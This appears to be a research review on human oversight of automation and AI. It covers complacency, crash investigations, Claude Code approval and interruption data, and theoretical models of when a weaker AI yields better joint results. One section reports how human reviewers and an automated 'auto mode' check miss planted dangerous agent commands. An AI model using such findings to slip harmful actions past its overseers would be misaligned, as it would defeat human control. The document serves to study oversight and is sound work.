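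Half of the participants had first read arguments by the AI for both possible answers. They moved less towards the AI's original answer than the other half did and, in an unplanned analysis, were right more often when that answer was wrong. But overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups (73% with the arguments, 69% without).

Seven minutes may be too short to check a point of contract law, and people had no source except the AI. The second experiment removed both limits. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 for each of 48 questions. For each question, the freelancers read an answer by GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens, which adds up to about 16 hours per person. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

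After all this work, they were right 74% of the time. A second group that also received the AI's suggestions on what to look up was right 73% of the time. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer unread. Doing the research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. These people hardly seem complacent, so a poor result doesn't have to mean that people stopped checking. When the subject is hard enough, people can check carefully and still not recognise the error, or find support for whatever the AI has just told them.

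In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who talked to an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the AI were less likely to be right. They suspect that the successful participants gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the AI's answer when they didn't. Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the work this way, but here people decided for themselves which questions to leave to the AI. This works only when people know things that the AI doesn't, which becomes less common as AI improves.

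The review of 106 experiments on people and AI, which Recchia and colleagues also discuss, found a similar pattern. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So a more accurate AI can make human checking less valuable even if people check as carefully as before.

### What the experiments measured

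The table covers this section's four main experiments. "Reliance" includes any measure of how far people followed the AI or wanted to use it.

| Experiment | What varied | AI's real accuracy | Effort | Reliance | Catch rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | AI's confidence in each case | 73% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthis and colleagues | Number of errors people saw | 50%, 70% or 90% | No | Yes | No | No |
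| Kokje and colleagues | Stated accuracy only | 93% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recchia and colleagues | Help with checking | 75% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the four experiments both varied the AI's real accuracy and measured what share of its errors people caught. The fact-checking experiment comes closest on effort and final decisions, but it doesn't give that share. The face-matching and oversight experiments do, but their AI was equally accurate throughout. The flight simulations of the 1990s are still a more direct test than any of these of whether people miss a larger share of a better AI's errors.

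The AIs' actual accuracy ranged from 50% to 93%, except for the perfect predictions that some recruiters received, which had no errors to catch. So none of these studies tested an AI that was right more than 95% of the time but still made some errors. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI was more than 95% certain of some estimates, but people saw these among many uncertain ones and could tell them apart.

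Part of the reason is practical. Each participant in the face-matching experiment judged 192 pairs, more cases than in any of the other three experiments. They saw the AI's advice on 144 of them, so if it had been 99% accurate, each participant would have seen only one or two errors. To show each person ten errors, the researchers would have needed to give them a thousand pairs with advice.

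## What happens when people use accurate AI in real work?

People who supervise automation at work often stop following every step, and some stop watching. But the evidence doesn't show that they catch a smaller share of errors because the automation has become more accurate. Most of the evidence comes from crash investigations, one company's data on how people use its programming tool, and people's own accounts of how they check. None of it follows the same people as the system they supervise improves. In the only experiment where the catch rate fell, paid testers noticed fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but the experiment didn't vary the AI's accuracy.

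### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip and had looked down for nearly a third of it.

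The operator looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash. The operator was complacent even by Moray and Inagaki's standard, since no sensible plan for dividing her attention would put watching a television show ahead of a person's safety.

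The Uber operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It said operators are more likely to become complacent and miss failures when the automation is better. It based this general claim on earlier research, including the 1993 flight simulations, and not on a comparison of Uber's own operators. Although a camera faced the driver's seat, investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed earlier video of her. She may have watched the road carefully on her first trips and gradually stopped, or used her phone from the start.

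The car was also far from highly accurate. Its software could not predict pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people who did. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. When it detected that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second, partly to let the operator take over. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system.

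The crash shows that a driver can stop watching a system that works on most trips, even when it has serious known weaknesses. It is not evidence that the driver would have watched a worse system more closely.

Even a full record of where drivers look would not show what share of hazards they catch, and drivers who look away for the same share of a trip can miss very different numbers of hazards. Suppose a driver catches a hazard if she looks at the road within two seconds of its appearing, and misses it otherwise. She looks away for a third of the trip whether she alternates two seconds of road with one second of phone or 52 seconds of road with 26 seconds of phone, but she misses no hazards with the first pattern and about 31% with the second. Earlier in the trip, Uber's operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

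### Hands-free driving

The newest official findings concern cars that the public can buy. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes eight days apart in 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, which steers, accelerates and brakes on highways while the driver keeps watching the road. One car hit a stationary vehicle in San Antonio and killed its driver. The other hit two stationary vehicles in Philadelphia and killed their drivers.

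*NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that neither the drivers nor Ford's BlueCruise system braked or tried to steer away in two fatal crashes. The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the system contributed to both. Ford replied that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Both statements can be true, because a system can work as designed and still fail to react to a stationary car, so it needs a driver who is watching.

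It is harder to tell how much of the inattention the automation caused. The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver was probably distracted by the navigation system. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone, according to findings quoted in Collision Repair Mag. People do these things in ordinary cars too. To conclude that overreliance caused a crash, investigators have to judge what the driver would have done if he had been steering.

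At the hearing on the two crashes, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that drivers using these systems are much more likely than others to focus on their phones or the car's screens, according to the Associated Press article *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. However, drivers choose when to switch the system on. They may do so on easy stretches of road, where they would have looked away more anyway, or because they want to use their phones. This comparison also tests the effect of handing over more of the work, rather than the effect of a system failing less often.

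A study could avoid some of these problems by recording where the same drivers look as they gain experience with a system. If they looked at the road less after a few months, the cause would more likely be experience than the kind of person who switches the system on. But if the system's reliability stayed the same, the study could not show whether drivers watch a system less when it is more reliable.

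Cameras in the car can also overestimate attention. The NTSB found that driver-monitoring systems can't distinguish someone looking at the road from someone holding a phone in front of their face, according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*. A study that relied on such a system would count some of the most distracted drivers as attentive.

Accident investigations also can't show how often people catch automation failures, because they only cover the failures that led to accidents. If a driver notices that the car hasn't reacted to a stopped vehicle and brakes in time, there is no crash to investigate. Suppose investigators find 20 crashes in which the automation failed and the driver didn't step in. If the automation failed 25 times in all, drivers caught 20% of its failures. If it failed 20,000 times, they caught 99.9%. The 20 crash reports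 would look the same in both cases, each describing a driver who wasn't paying attention.

Counting every fatal crash of a partly automated car as a failure of vigilance would exaggerate the problem, because some crashes have little to do with how closely the driver was watching. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a woman's home and killed her. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, which suggests that the car's self-driving software was not to blame, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

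### From approving each step to watching for trouble

*AI agents* are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Their developers can record what users do in ordinary sessions as well as ones that go wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. In early 2026, it asked users to approve each action by default. Users could also turn on automatic approval for all actions and interrupt the agent if they saw something they didn't like.

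Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they had completed. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions' experience) | over 40% (750 sessions' experience) |
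| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions' experience) | about 9% |

Experienced users approved fewer actions individually, which looks like less careful checking, but they also stepped in more often. Anthropic explains this as a change in how they supervise. Newer users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and watch for trouble. The expense clerk would make the same change if she let the AI pay claims on its own and stopped only the payments that looked odd.

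This is plausible, so the rise in automatic approval doesn't by itself show that people became less vigilant. But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that they stayed vigilant, either. Someone who approves each command can refuse a bad one when the agent asks for approval, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, she has to interrupt to stop the same command. Interruptions could therefore rise even if she objected to fewer commands than before.

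Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users were correcting the agent or giving it technical context it lacked. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue by themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

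The experienced users also used the tool unusually often. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the data five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who tried the tool and gave up count among the newer users but not the experienced ones. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore have existed from the first day, because people who like to delegate are more likely to become heavy users.

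Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closer to showing what happens when an agent improves. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff might have been checking less, or there might have been less to correct.

Which of these is right depends partly on the starting success rate. As a rough calculation, suppose that sessions in general improved as much as the hardest tasks did. If the success rate rose from 30% to 60%, failures fell by 43%, close to the 39% fall in interventions, so staff intervened about as often per failure as before. If it rose from 20% to 40%, failures fell by only 25%, so staff intervened less often per failure, though this might be because they made fewer pointless interventions.

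Users also let the agent work for longer. Among the longest 0.1% of turns, the duration rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Anthropic suggests that experienced users gradually came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, while the product improved. Any of these changes would lengthen a turn, so its length doesn't measure how much people trust the AI or how closely they watch it.

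Skipping the individual steps may also be less risky in programming than in some other fields, because a developer can run the finished program to see whether it works. A lawyer who lets an agent draft a contract has no comparable test and may have to read every clause. Anthropic notes that people in such fields may be slower to move away from checking each step.

### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

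Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users grant 97% of the agent's requests for approval, which the company takes as a sign that many people click without reading. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work.

A 97% approval rate could also mean that users caught every error, if 3% of the commands were bad and users refused only those. The rejected plans don't show whether users were checking for errors, because a user may turn down a sound plan when she wants something else. To find out whether people read the requests, researchers have to insert a command that users should refuse.

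Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits both the decline in attention that Mackworth found and the finding in *Looks Fine to Me* that people caught fewer defects when they hadn't just seen a failure. But most of the misses can't be due to a long run of safe requests, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even near the start. Testers who clicked through requests without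 reading them may also have reached 50 requests sooner, which would exaggerate the decline.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic was also arguing for a new feature, "auto mode", which uses an automated check instead of the user to review each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' low catch rate is still hard to dismiss, because the commands were meant to be obvious, but it may not be a good estimate for people working on their own projects.

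The comparison is also a rare example of a better checker leaving harder errors behind. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and testers caught only 6 of those, or about 5%. Of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, testers caught 137, or about 15%. If both groups of commands had been equally easy for people to spot, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The testers never saw auto mode's verdicts, so the verdicts can't have made them less careful. Someone who reviewed only what auto mode let through would probably catch a smaller share of bad commands from the start, even if she tried as hard as the testers did.

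Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that asking people to approve every step can lead to worse results than an automated check. However, users choose their mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Flagged sessions also exclude most of the work that went well.

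These findings don't show whether people check less because the agent is accurate or because it asks for approval too often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people have to approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. If an agent asked half as often, people might check each request more carefully, even if the agent made just as many mistakes. The 5% catch rate late in a session may therefore be due as much to the number of requests as to how rarely one of them was dangerous.

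In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who rely on agents become less attentive and also gradually lose the skills they need to recognise a mistake, because they get less practice at the work itself. They base this on earlier research about automation and AI use. A programmer who lost these skills could miss errors she once would have caught, even while reading every line. This would be a different problem from complacency, because concentrating harder wouldn't bring her skills back.

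### What users notice about their own checking

Logs record what people clicked but not why. *Looks Fine to Me* interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. Some had decided to check less because the AI seemed good. One said they looked closely at its work at first, then concluded, "I can offload this. Let it do it." Others checked less when they were in a hurry or the task didn't matter much.

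Some of these users knew they were checking less. One called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others noticed only afterwards. After the AI cited an article that didn't exist, one user realised they had stopped checking, and said this "snapped me out of it". Another said they might not notice at all when they were very busy.

These accounts support the idea that a run of good results leads people to check less, and they show that checking less can be a choice or a lapse. They can't show how common either is, because the researchers asked specifically about occasions when people had not checked carefully, and 12 people are too few to estimate a rate. People also can't report lapses they never noticed.

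In the same study's programming experiment, the 36 participants found and fixed 28 of the agent's 71 hidden defects, or 39%. When they failed, they usually felt sure of their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures for which they gave a rating.

People were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. Each person tended to report more thorough checking on tasks where she had spent longer, and on those where she had caught the defect. But people who generally rated themselves as more thorough were not reliably more thorough than those who rated themselves lower. Self-reports may therefore be more useful for comparing one person's tasks than for comparing different people.

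In the programming experiment, participants who often used agents caught about as many defects as those who seldom did. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If this holds more widely, the heavy users in Anthropic's data may not have become worse at catching errors just because they approved more actions automatically. To find out, researchers would have to count the errors these users let pass in their sessions, then compare the same people on similar tasks with an older and a newer model.

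## Can a less accurate AI lead to better joint results?

In theory, a less accurate AI can lead to better joint results, but only under narrow conditions, and no experiment has clearly shown this. In the models that predict it, a worker who makes an effort finds the right answer more reliably than the AI, but she makes that effort less often as the AI improves. The effect is largest when she can't tell which AI recommendations are doubtful, and it matters most when other people bear the consequences of her mistakes.

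### A worker who can buy the right answer

Dell'Acqua wrote a mathematical model to accompany his recruiting experiment. A worker has to hire or reject an applicant, who is either good or bad, and an AI gives the applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1. The worker can follow the score without effort, or spend effort *C* to learn the right answer for certain. She earns 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one.

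The AI's precision is a number *a*, which is at least 1. Good applicants' scores follow the density *a* *s*^(*a* − 1), and bad applicants' scores follow the mirror image, *a*(1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1). When *a* is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of applicant, so the AI is useless. As *a* grows, good applicants' scores bunch up near 1 and bad applicants' scores near 0. If half of the applicants are good, the odds that an applicant with score *s* is good are

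[*s*/(1 − *s*)]^(*a* − 1) to 1

The worker investigates only if following the score would give her a chance of error greater than *C*. With *C* = 0.2, she investigates when the applicant has between a 20% and an 80% chance of being good (odds between 1 to 4 and 4 to 1).

When *a* = 2, the odds reach 4 to 1 at a score of 0.8 and, by symmetry, fall to 1 to 4 at 0.2. Every score is equally likely across all applicants, so she investigates the 60% who score between 0.2 and 0.8. She follows the score for the other 40% and is wrong about a tenth of them, or 4% of all applicants, so joint accuracy is 96%. Each investigation lowers her payoff by 0.2, so her average payoff is 0.96 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.84.

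The table gives the same calculation for four levels of precision. The AI alone is right in a share 1 − (½)^*a* of cases.

| Precision *a* | AI alone | Applicants she investigates | Joint accuracy | Payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 6% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

The worker makes perfect decisions with the useless AI but not with the 96.9% accurate one, because with the useless AI the worker investigates everybody. As the AI improves, joint accuracy falls to a low of about 95.6%, when the AI alone is right about 80% of the time, and then rises again. At this cost of effort, even the model predicts almost no difference between AIs as accurate as the two imperfect ones in the recruiting experiment, with joint accuracy of 96.0% for the 75% AI and 95.9% for the 85% AI.

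Because the curve is U-shaped, joint accuracy is highest at its two ends. An employer who cared only about accuracy would choose a perfect AI if one existed and otherwise no AI. The model therefore gives no reason to seek a moderately accurate AI, although people often cite the recruiting study as a reason to do so.

The worker's own payoff rises with each row of the table. She skips an investigation only when the burden of doing it outweighs the risk of error it removes, so skipping it leaves her better off on average. If she worked for herself, the more accurate AI would always be the better choice, even where it made her less accurate.

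### What if checking doesn't give the right answer?

The result depends on the assumption that a worker who investigates always finds the right answer. Dell'Acqua argues that decisions are perfect with either a useless AI or a perfect one, while anything in between leaves some errors, so accuracy must dip somewhere. This proof fails if workers can make mistakes after investigating, because their decisions would no longer be perfect with a useless AI. He acknowledges that the curve would then be J-shaped, with a smaller dip followed by a rise above where it started.

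Suppose the worker is right only 85% of the time when she investigates, and investigating still lowers her payoff by 0.2. She now investigates only when following the AI would give her less than a 65% chance of being right.

| AI alone | Joint accuracy if investigating is always right | Joint accuracy if investigating is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 100% | 85.0% |
| 75.0% | 96.0% | 83.3% |
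| 87.5% | 96.3% | 90.7% |
| 96.9% | 98.8% | 97.5% |

She still does slightly worse with the 75% AI than on her own. But with the 87.5% AI, she now does better than on her own, and more than seven points better than with the 75% AI.

In Dell'Acqua's version, the worker and an imperfect AI together always do better than that AI alone, because she replaces only doubtful recommendations, and always with the right answer. His recruiters, however, did much worse than the 85%-accurate AI alone, because their own effort was far from certain to produce the right answer.

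The same assumption produces the model's second result, that people make better decisions if they underestimate the AI. Underestimating it makes them investigate more, which never hurts accuracy in the model. Dell'Acqua notes that the model leaves out people who are less accurate than the AI but too confident in themselves to follow it. Those people would do better if they trusted it more. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were overconfident in this way, which suggests that such people are common.

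### When the AI doesn't show its doubts

The dip in the first table is small partly because the worker can use the AI's scores to decide which cases to investigate. When a score is 0.55, she knows that the AI is close to guessing, so she investigates, however good the AI is overall. She couldn't do this with the many AIs that give only a verdict.

Suppose the worker sees only "hire" or "reject" and knows how often the AI is right. Investigating an applicant lowers her payoff by 0.2 and, as before, always gives the right answer. If the AI is 75% accurate, each recommendation has a 25% chance of being wrong, so she investigates every applicant and makes no mistakes. If the AI is 85% accurate, that chance is 15%, so she investigates nobody and is right 85% of the time. Her payoff rises from 0.80 to 0.85, but joint accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

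The operator who stopped looking at a gauge once it rarely failed behaved in the same all-or-nothing way. Real people probably change more gradually, since they differ in how much effort they find checking takes, and they seldom know an AI's accuracy exactly and often underestimate it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which every participant used an aid that was right 75% of the time. Participants who were told it was 60% or 75% reliable underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% gave more accurate estimates. If users are slow to recognise that an AI has improved, they will keep checking it for longer.

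### Who pays for the errors?

A recruiter who wrongly rejects an applicant may lose part of a bonus. The applicant loses a chance at the job, and the employer loses a good engineer without ever finding out. The recruiter has little reason to consider their losses when deciding how carefully to review an application.

Suppose each wrong decision in Dell'Acqua's model costs 20 in total, of which the worker bears 1. With the useless AI, she investigates every applicant, so the total cost is 0.20 per applicant, all of it effort. With the 96.9% AI, errors cost 0.24 per applicant and effort costs 0.01. The total cost is therefore slightly lower with the useless AI, though the worker herself is better off with the 96.9% AI. If the total cost of an error is less than about 15 times the worker's share, the 96.9% AI gives the lower total cost.

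If she bore the whole cost of an error, 20, she would investigate whenever the chance of error was above 1%. With the 96.9% AI, she would then investigate about a quarter of the applicants instead of 6%. The total cost would fall to about 0.07 per applicant, far below the 0.20 with the useless AI. So the better AI does harm here only because the person deciding how much to check doesn't bear most of the cost of errors.

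In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model a firm that has to choose a project without knowing which ones are worthwhile. Its AI identifies the worthwhile ones with probability *E*, and an employee does so with probability *e*, which depends on her effort. The firm can give the final decision to either. If the AI decides, the firm uses the employee's choice only when the AI has found nothing, so her work matters less as the AI improves.

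In their simplest example, effort costs the employee *e*²/2 and she chooses *e* = 1 − *E*. Suppose that the AI picks the project that is best for the firm, while the employee picks one she likes better, worth only 80% as much to the firm. The firm can then expect

*E* + 0.8(1 − *E*)²

as a share of what the best project would earn. The second term is the chance that the AI fails, times the chance that the employee succeeds, times the value of her choice.

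With no AI, the employee always finds a project and the firm gets 0.80. The firm does worst, at 0.69, with an AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time. It gets back to 0.80 only when the AI succeeds 75% of the time, so a firm whose best available AI succeeded half the time would do better without it. At 90%, the firm gets 0.91.

Athey and colleagues also show that the firm always wants a better AI if the employee's interests are far enough from its own, because her effort is then worth little to it, or if she reduces her effort only slightly as the AI improves. The firm would give a perfect AI the authority to decide. They use the term "unreliable AI" for an AI that a firm deliberately makes worse than is technically possible. They also describe "antagonistic AI", which is biased towards choices the employee dislikes. If she has the final say and the firm uses the AI's choice only when she finds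 nothing, she works harder to avoid ending up with the AI's choice. They present both as possibilities that follow from the model and give no example of a firm that has done either.

In a newer model, the change in behaviour is sudden. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to the AI, or hand it over and check the result. In the main example, she succeeds 75% of the time when working alone. Success is worth 8 to her and 14 to her institution, while failure loses her 6 and the institution 12.

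Suppose a worker in this example is poor at spotting the AI's errors, and doing the task costs her 2. Doing it herself gives her 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2 = 2.5. Handing it to an AI that succeeds with probability *p*, without checking, gives her 14*p* − 6, which is more than 2.5 once *p* exceeds about 61%. With a 60% AI, she does the task herself and succeeds 75% of the time. With a 65% AI, she hands it over, and the success rate drops to 65%. The success rate then rises as the AI improves, but it returns to 75% only when the AI is 75% accurate.

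By contrast, a worker who is good at spotting errors (with a "verification reliability" of 1 in the model instead of 0.1) hands the task to the same 65% AI and checks the result, and the final success rate is about 80%. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI can make some workers more valuable to their institution and others less so, even if nobody is biased or mistaken about the AI. If the worker and the institution have the same payoffs, access to an AI never lowers the institution's payoff in their model.

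The weaker worker's decline also depends on her handing work to an AI that is less accurate than she is. If the AI is already more accurate, leaving the task to it raises the success rate.

### How far would checking have to fall?

Even without a theory of effort, arithmetic limits how often a better AI can lead to worse results. Leave wrongful overrides aside for the moment. Suppose the weaker AI has an error rate *e*₁ and its users miss a share *m*₁ of its errors, while the better AI has a lower error rate *e*₂ and its users miss a share *m*₂. The better AI lets more errors through only if *e*₂*m*₂ is greater than *e*₁*m*₁, or

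*m*₁ < (*e*₂/*e*₁) × *m*₂

*m*₂ is the share of errors that users miss, so it can't exceed 1. A reversal can therefore happen only if users of the weaker AI miss less than *e*₂/*e*₁ of its errors.

| Accuracy of the weaker and better AI | Limit on the share missed with the weaker AI, if nobody checks the better one | The same limit, if users of the better AI miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 85% | 60% | 30% |
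| 75% and 95% | 20% | 10% |
| 75% and 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 95% and 99% | 20% | 10% |

More errors can therefore get through with the 95% AI than with the 75% AI only if users of the 75% AI catch more than 80% of its errors. People in several of the experiments caught far fewer. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants missed about 62% of the errors of an AI that was right 75% of the time, so 15.5% of their answers were AI errors they had missed. With an AI that was right 85% of the time, 15% of the answers would have been AI errors even if nobody had checked them.

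The paid testers who worked with Anthropic's coding agent missed about 86% of the planted dangerous commands. If another agent issued 15% fewer such commands, fewer would get through even if its users approved everything. A less accurate AI can lead to better joint results only if people are very alert when they use it, and few of the experiments have found people who are.

The limit covers only missed errors, but wrongful overrides can also shift the final result in either direction. People usually overrule a more accurate AI less often, which improves its joint results, but it also gives them more correct recommendations that they could wrongly override. The recruiters' estimated catch rates differed by more than enough to meet the 60% condition, but their wrongful overrides cancelled out most of the difference.

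The limit also applies separately to each kind of error. An upgrade that halves total errors may leave one kind as common as before. For that kind, *e*₂/*e*₁ is 1, so any fall in the catch rate lets more of those errors through.

### A better teammate for another reason

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* is often cited alongside the recruiting study because it answers no to the question in its title. Its simulated user accepts the AI's confident answers and reworks the rest, so improving the answers she reworks doesn't improve the joint result. This argument doesn't involve people becoming careless.

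Suppose the expense clerk works this way and is right on 85% of the claims she reworks. The first AI is confident about 500 of 1,000 claims and right on 475 of them. It is right on 370 of the 500 it is unsure about, so its accuracy is 84.5%. The second AI is confident about 700 claims and right on 665 of them, but it is right on only 150 of the other 300, so its accuracy is 81.5%. With the first AI, the final decisions are right on 475 + 425 = 900 claims. With the second, they are right on 665 + 255 = 920, although the clerk is equally careful and reworks 200 fewer claims.

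The study trained AIs to maximise the team's payoff instead of their own accuracy. In the main simulations, the person was always right when she did the task herself, but the team then earned only half as much as when she followed correct advice from the AI. Following wrong advice lost the team as much as following correct advice earned. She therefore did best by following the AI whenever its confidence was at least 75%.

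On one artificial dataset, this training lowered a simple model's accuracy from 85.8% to 69.3% but raised the team's payoff, calculated from actual outcomes, from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real datasets (two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital), this payoff fell for both kinds of model tested. The *expected* payoff, which depends on the AI's confidence in the right answer, usually rose.

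The training method was part of the problem. When the researchers cut each dataset down to two features and searched exhaustively for the AI with the best actual payoff, they found small gains of 0.005 and 0.007 on two of the four real datasets. On the other two, the AI they found did slightly worse on new cases than the most accurate one.

With one of the credit datasets, training for the team's expected payoff produced an AI whose confidence was always low, so the simulated person made every decision herself. The ordinary AI was right 73% of the time, but the team's expected payoff with it was slightly lower than the person's alone. Similarly, in the effort models, the best option is often to use no AI rather than a mediocre one.

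The gains also mostly shrank as the penalty for mistakes rose. For the hospital data, the gain in expected payoff fell from 0.066 to 0.008 and then to zero as the penalty rose from one to five times the value of a right decision. At the highest penalty, the person follows the AI only when it is at least 92% confident, so its answers affect fewer decisions.

These simulations involved no people, so they can't show whether real users follow confident advice and rework the rest as consistently as the simulated users do. Whether or not they do, two AIs can differ in how useful they are to a team because they make their errors in different places. A developer who wants the more useful AI should aim for accuracy in the cases where people will follow it. Making the AI less accurate across the board would not achieve that.

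### What happens as aids become more reliable?

Experiments on automated aids mostly show people doing better as the aids improve, which suggests that weaker AIs don't generally lead to better results. In a 2007 synthesis of earlier studies, Wickens and Dixon estimated that aids help people when their reliability is above about 70%, and that less reliable aids can make people do worse than they would with no aid.

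*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% reliability. When the aid is more reliable than the person, the two together do better than the person alone, but worse than if the person had depended on the aid completely. People depend on the aid less as its reliability falls, but below the threshold they may still use it when they would do better to ignore it. They may do this to save attention for other tasks, so a poor aid doesn't necessarily keep them alert.

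The threshold is only a rough guide to AI advice, because a person's own accuracy matters too. An AI that is right 75% of the time may help someone who is right 60% of the time, but it can't do much for someone who is right 95% of the time.

People also benefit much less from a good aid than they could. McCarley (2020) had people detect signals using an aid that displayed its judgement and level of certainty. The aid's sensitivity (d′) was 3, so it would be right about 93% of the time if half the trials contained signals and it favoured neither answer. The teams of person and aid performed close to the least efficient of the models he compared them with, while pairs of people combined their judgements considerably more efficiently. McCarley attributes the poor results to people using the aid too little, which is a different problem from following it carelessly.

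The most direct recent comparison is Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, in which 36 students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses as quickly as they could. Each student did 400 trials with no aid, 400 with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and 400 with one that was right 50% of the time. Half the shapes were hard to tell apart. Students learned after each trial whether they had been right.

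With two categories, an aid that is right 50% of the time is no better than tossing a coin. On the trials students answered correctly, they took significantly longer with this aid than with none, so they may have spent time weighing worthless advice. Response times with the 82% aid did not differ significantly from those in either other condition. The recruiters with the weaker AI also took longer than those with none, but the students' results with the 50% aid show that extra time doesn't necessarily mean useful checking. When the aids' suggestions were right, students were generally about as efficient as without help, though Zhang and colleagues report that aids helped with the difficult shapes.

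The study is less informative about complacency because Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time on difficult shapes when the 82% aid misled them. The researchers took these errors as a sign that the students were not engaged in the task. But these students may be the very ones who had stopped checking a reliable aid, so results from the remaining 32 could make relying on it look safer than it was.

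There is little evidence from real work. Dell'Acqua cites a study of restaurant inspections by Glaeser and colleagues (2021), which found that algorithms helped, but that sophisticated ones helped no more than simple ones. He notes that this could happen if decision-makers relaxed when using the better algorithm. It could also happen if they often overruled it, or if it was only slightly better. The sophisticated algorithms did no worse than the simple ones.

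### The meta-analysis and what it compares

In the review of 106 experiments that several of the studies above cite (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), people working with an AI performed on average a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall came from tasks where the AI alone did better than the person alone.

The meta-analysis compares the team with whichever does better alone, the people or the AI. A more accurate AI can therefore turn a gain into a loss even as it makes the team's decisions more accurate. Suppose people are right 70% of the time alone. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, they reach 73%, three points better than people alone. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they reach 85%, which is 12 points higher than with the weaker AI but five points lower than the stronger AI alone.

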